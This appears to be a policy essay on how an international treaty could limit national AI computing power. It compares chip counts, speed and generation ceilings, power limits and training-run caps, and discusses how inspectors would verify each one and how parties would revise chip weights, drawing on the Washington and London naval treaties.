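An exception for broken chips would create a loophole in a minimum age for replacement. The naval treaties let a country replace a ship immediately if it was lost or accidentally destroyed. If a similar exception let the owner of 100,000 H100s replace 10,000 of them each year with the newest model, the fleet would reach about 240,000 H100-equivalents after six years without any chip reaching the minimum age. Some of those chips might really have failed, since 10,000 a year out of 100,000 is close to the rate of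 GPU-related failures in Meta's training of Llama 3.1. A treaty could close the loophole by requiring that replacements be the same model and come from a monitored stock of spares.

### Ceilings on each chip or generation

A limit on the speed of each chip works like the 35,000-ton limit on battleships. If no chip may be faster than an H100, 100,000 chips can supply at most 100,000 H100-equivalents, whatever their age. Manufacturers could still make chips of that speed cheaper and more efficient.

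Governments could enforce this rule at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could test samples at a few plants before the chips reached buyers.

A ceiling on chip speed would prevent anyone from using a faster chip, even for harmless work. Manufacturers would also have a reason to improve whatever the ceiling left out, as navies did with their cruisers. The H200, for example, would be allowed despite its larger memory. The ceiling would also have to cover memory and the links between chips to prevent large gains in the number of agents each chip can run.

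A treaty could instead give each generation its own ceiling. For example, it could allow 50,000 Hopper chips, each as fast as an H100, and 20,000 Blackwell chips, each 2.5 times as fast, for a total of 100,000 H100-equivalents. When a new generation appeared, the parties would have to reduce one of the existing ceilings to make room for it. If they added 10,000 chips that were each 6.3 times as fast as an H100 without reducing a ceiling, the total would rise by 63%.

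The London treaty used separate ceilings of this kind for cruisers with guns above and below 6.1 inches. Within weeks of signing, the American government asked Japan and Britain to confirm that a navy could replace an old ship only with one from the same group, and both agreed. Under an equivalent rule for chips, a Blackwell chip could not take a slot reserved for Hoppers. Inspectors could check this by reading the model number, but a chip treaty would need its own list of models. Otherwise, a manufacturer could sell a much better chip under an old generation's name.

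### A limit on electric power

A treaty could limit the country's AI chips to 70 megawatts, the power that 100,000 H100s draw, and let the country choose how many chips to run. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, which compounds to a 7.5-fold improvement over six years. The same 70 megawatts would then power about 750,000 H100-equivalents, even more than a limit on the number of chips allows in the example.

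A power limit would have worked better than this comparison suggests, because the 36% and 40% trends come from different selections of chips. Nvidia's main data-centre chips became 18 times as fast between the V100 and the B200, but only 5.4 times as fast per watt, so a power limit would have loosened much more slowly than a limit on the number of chips. It would also have given Nvidia less reason to put more silicon into each package.

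Owners could still gain by choosing more efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists Meta's MTIA chip at up to 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt and the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion. Switching from H100s to MTIAs would raise peak computing power by half without using more electricity. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* also advertises power-management technology that fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same amount of power.

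The work done per megawatt can rise much faster than arithmetic speed per watt. NVIDIA reports that its Vera Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times the output of a GB300 rack per megawatt when running coding agents. That figure applies to one model at 160 tokens per second for each user, so it is a poor guide to other work. But the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also finds that energy efficiency per AI task is improving at an unprecedented rate.

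Where inspectors measure power also matters. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, and the rest goes to cooling and other equipment. At that share, a building with 100,000 H100s would need about 175 megawatts. If its owner raised the chips' share to 60%, the building could run 150,000 H100s on the same power.

Inspectors would need meters on every generator and battery as well as on the grid connection, because grid records would miss power generated on site. Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that many AI companies generate power this way, usually from natural gas, and says that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days.

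### A limit on training runs

A treaty can also limit the total number of operations used to train one model. A limit of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) stays the same whether the owner uses H100s or much faster chips. Unlike a cap on a country's chips, this limit would directly stop the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute that Epoch AI reports.

Faster chips would still let a developer train more models. At half their peak speed, 100,000 H100s can complete about sixteen runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A fleet that grew to 630,000 H100-equivalents under a plain chip count could complete about a hundred. The limit also doesn't restrict running finished models, and better algorithms would make each permitted run more productive.

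The treaty would need to define a training run precisely, because a limit on the final run alone would miss most of the computing companies use for research and development. Ostrovsky cites Epoch AI's finding that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. Final runs account for less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

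Developers could also split one project into several runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs, and further training of a finished model as ways around a threshold. Developers could also spread training across many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several groups of about 5,000 chips could work together on a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

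Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry a finished model's text output, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check this connection without seeing the developer's code, though they would need ongoing access to the building.

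### Counting chips and measuring performance

The best argument for a plain count is that inspectors could start using it soon. Each chip can carry a unique identifier that stays the same whatever software its owner runs. Inspectors could compare the identifiers at a declared site with the manufacturer's records to find chips that are missing or do not belong there. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if countries gave them access to their data centres.

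Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips at a site had no registered identifier, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes random inspections of this kind for the harder task of finding out whether any chip took part in a forbidden training run.

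In Shavit's system, each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in its memory. The developer keeps a record of the training, and inspectors check that repeating parts of it would produce the saved weights. The system also requires complete records of who owns which chips, because a developer could otherwise train a forbidden model on chips that inspectors did not know about. A limit on training runs therefore needs an accurate count of chips as well as much else:

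| Limit | What inspectors check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain or falling count | Each chip's identifier | Hidden chips |
| Weighted cap or generation ceilings | Identifier and model | Hidden chips and agreement on the list |
| Speed ceiling | Identifier, model and tests of samples | Disabled circuits that an owner could restore |
| Minimum age | Identifier and installation date | False reports of broken chips |
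| Electric power | Meters on all power supplies | Unreported generators |
| Training runs | What the chips have calculated | Methods that still need years of research |

A weighted cap is almost as easy to inspect as a plain count if the treaty fixes one weight for each model. An inspector who finds 10,000 B200s looks up the B200's weight and multiplies it by 10,000. Inspectors would find it hard to verify how much useful work those chips do.

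*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) shows why one number cannot describe how well a chip runs language models. The paper's mathematical model estimates how quickly and cheaply a group of chips can run a language model, given their arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, and the bandwidth and delays of the network between them. It also searches for the best way to divide the work among the chips and the best number of requests to handle together. The result is a curve that shows how much each increase in speed adds to the cost per token. Two chips could rank differently at different speeds.

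Meters inside chips could count the operations each chip performs. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for this, but they were designed for finding faults and can be manipulated through the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. Ansari says secure meters still need research, and cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years and putting them into enough chips would take four more. Owners could replace most of today's chips in that time.

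Power readings offer a less direct check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could estimate a data centre's total computing from its power use and compare that with the work its owner declares. This requires knowing how efficiently the chips could have performed each task, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem. The paper describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as much closer to ready, and both could help inspectors find hidden chips.

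Hidden chips are the main weakness of a plain count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced about three-quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or millions have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site can hold about 10,000 H100s by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion, or a tenth of the cap in the example. If new chips could still reach such a site and efficiency improved by 40% a year, its capacity would rise to about 75,000 H100-equivalents after six years.

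Tracking new chips from the factory would prevent most of that growth. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because so few companies make the chips. A country's hidden chips would then matter less as they aged. This only partly favours plain counts, because every other limit on chips needs the same tracking.

### Who would revise the weights

Someone has to assign a weight to each new chip and decide when an old weight has become misleading. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China governs the agreement, and a technical body coordinates the restrictions and inspections. They want few countries to have a say over changes so that the council can act quickly. But if both members must agree, either can block a revision.

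A country would often have good reason to oppose a change to a chip's weight. Suppose the official weight of a GB300 is 2.5, and the technical body recommends 5 because the chip is so good at running agents. A country with 40,000 GB300s would go from exactly its limit of 100,000 to twice that, and would have to give up half its chips. A rival with older chips would support the change. Both could find technical arguments for their positions, because the right weight depends on what people use the chip for.

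The parties could reduce this conflict by applying a new weight only to chips installed after the decision. Owners would keep what they had, but the old weight's error would remain in the existing fleet for several years. The parties' incentives also depend on how a new model is treated before they agree on its weight. If it counts as one H100, countries that can buy it gain from every month of delay. If nobody may install it, those countries have a reason to settle quickly, while their rivals have a reason to stall. A provisional weight based on the chip's highest advertised speed would give both sides less to gain from delay.

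A formula that adjusts the limit automatically would avoid repeated votes, but not every law includes one. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari notes that officials can update this threshold but that the law has no formula for updating it automatically, even though the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months.

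The naval treaties used two other approaches. The Washington treaty required a conference after eight years to consider changes in response to "possible technical and scientific developments". The London treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but a member could raise its own tonnage if a country outside those limits built ships that threatened its security. The member had to explain the increase first, and the other members could then raise their tonnage in proportion. A similar clause for chips would prevent one country from blocking a response to a rival outside the treaty, but each use would allow more computing power.
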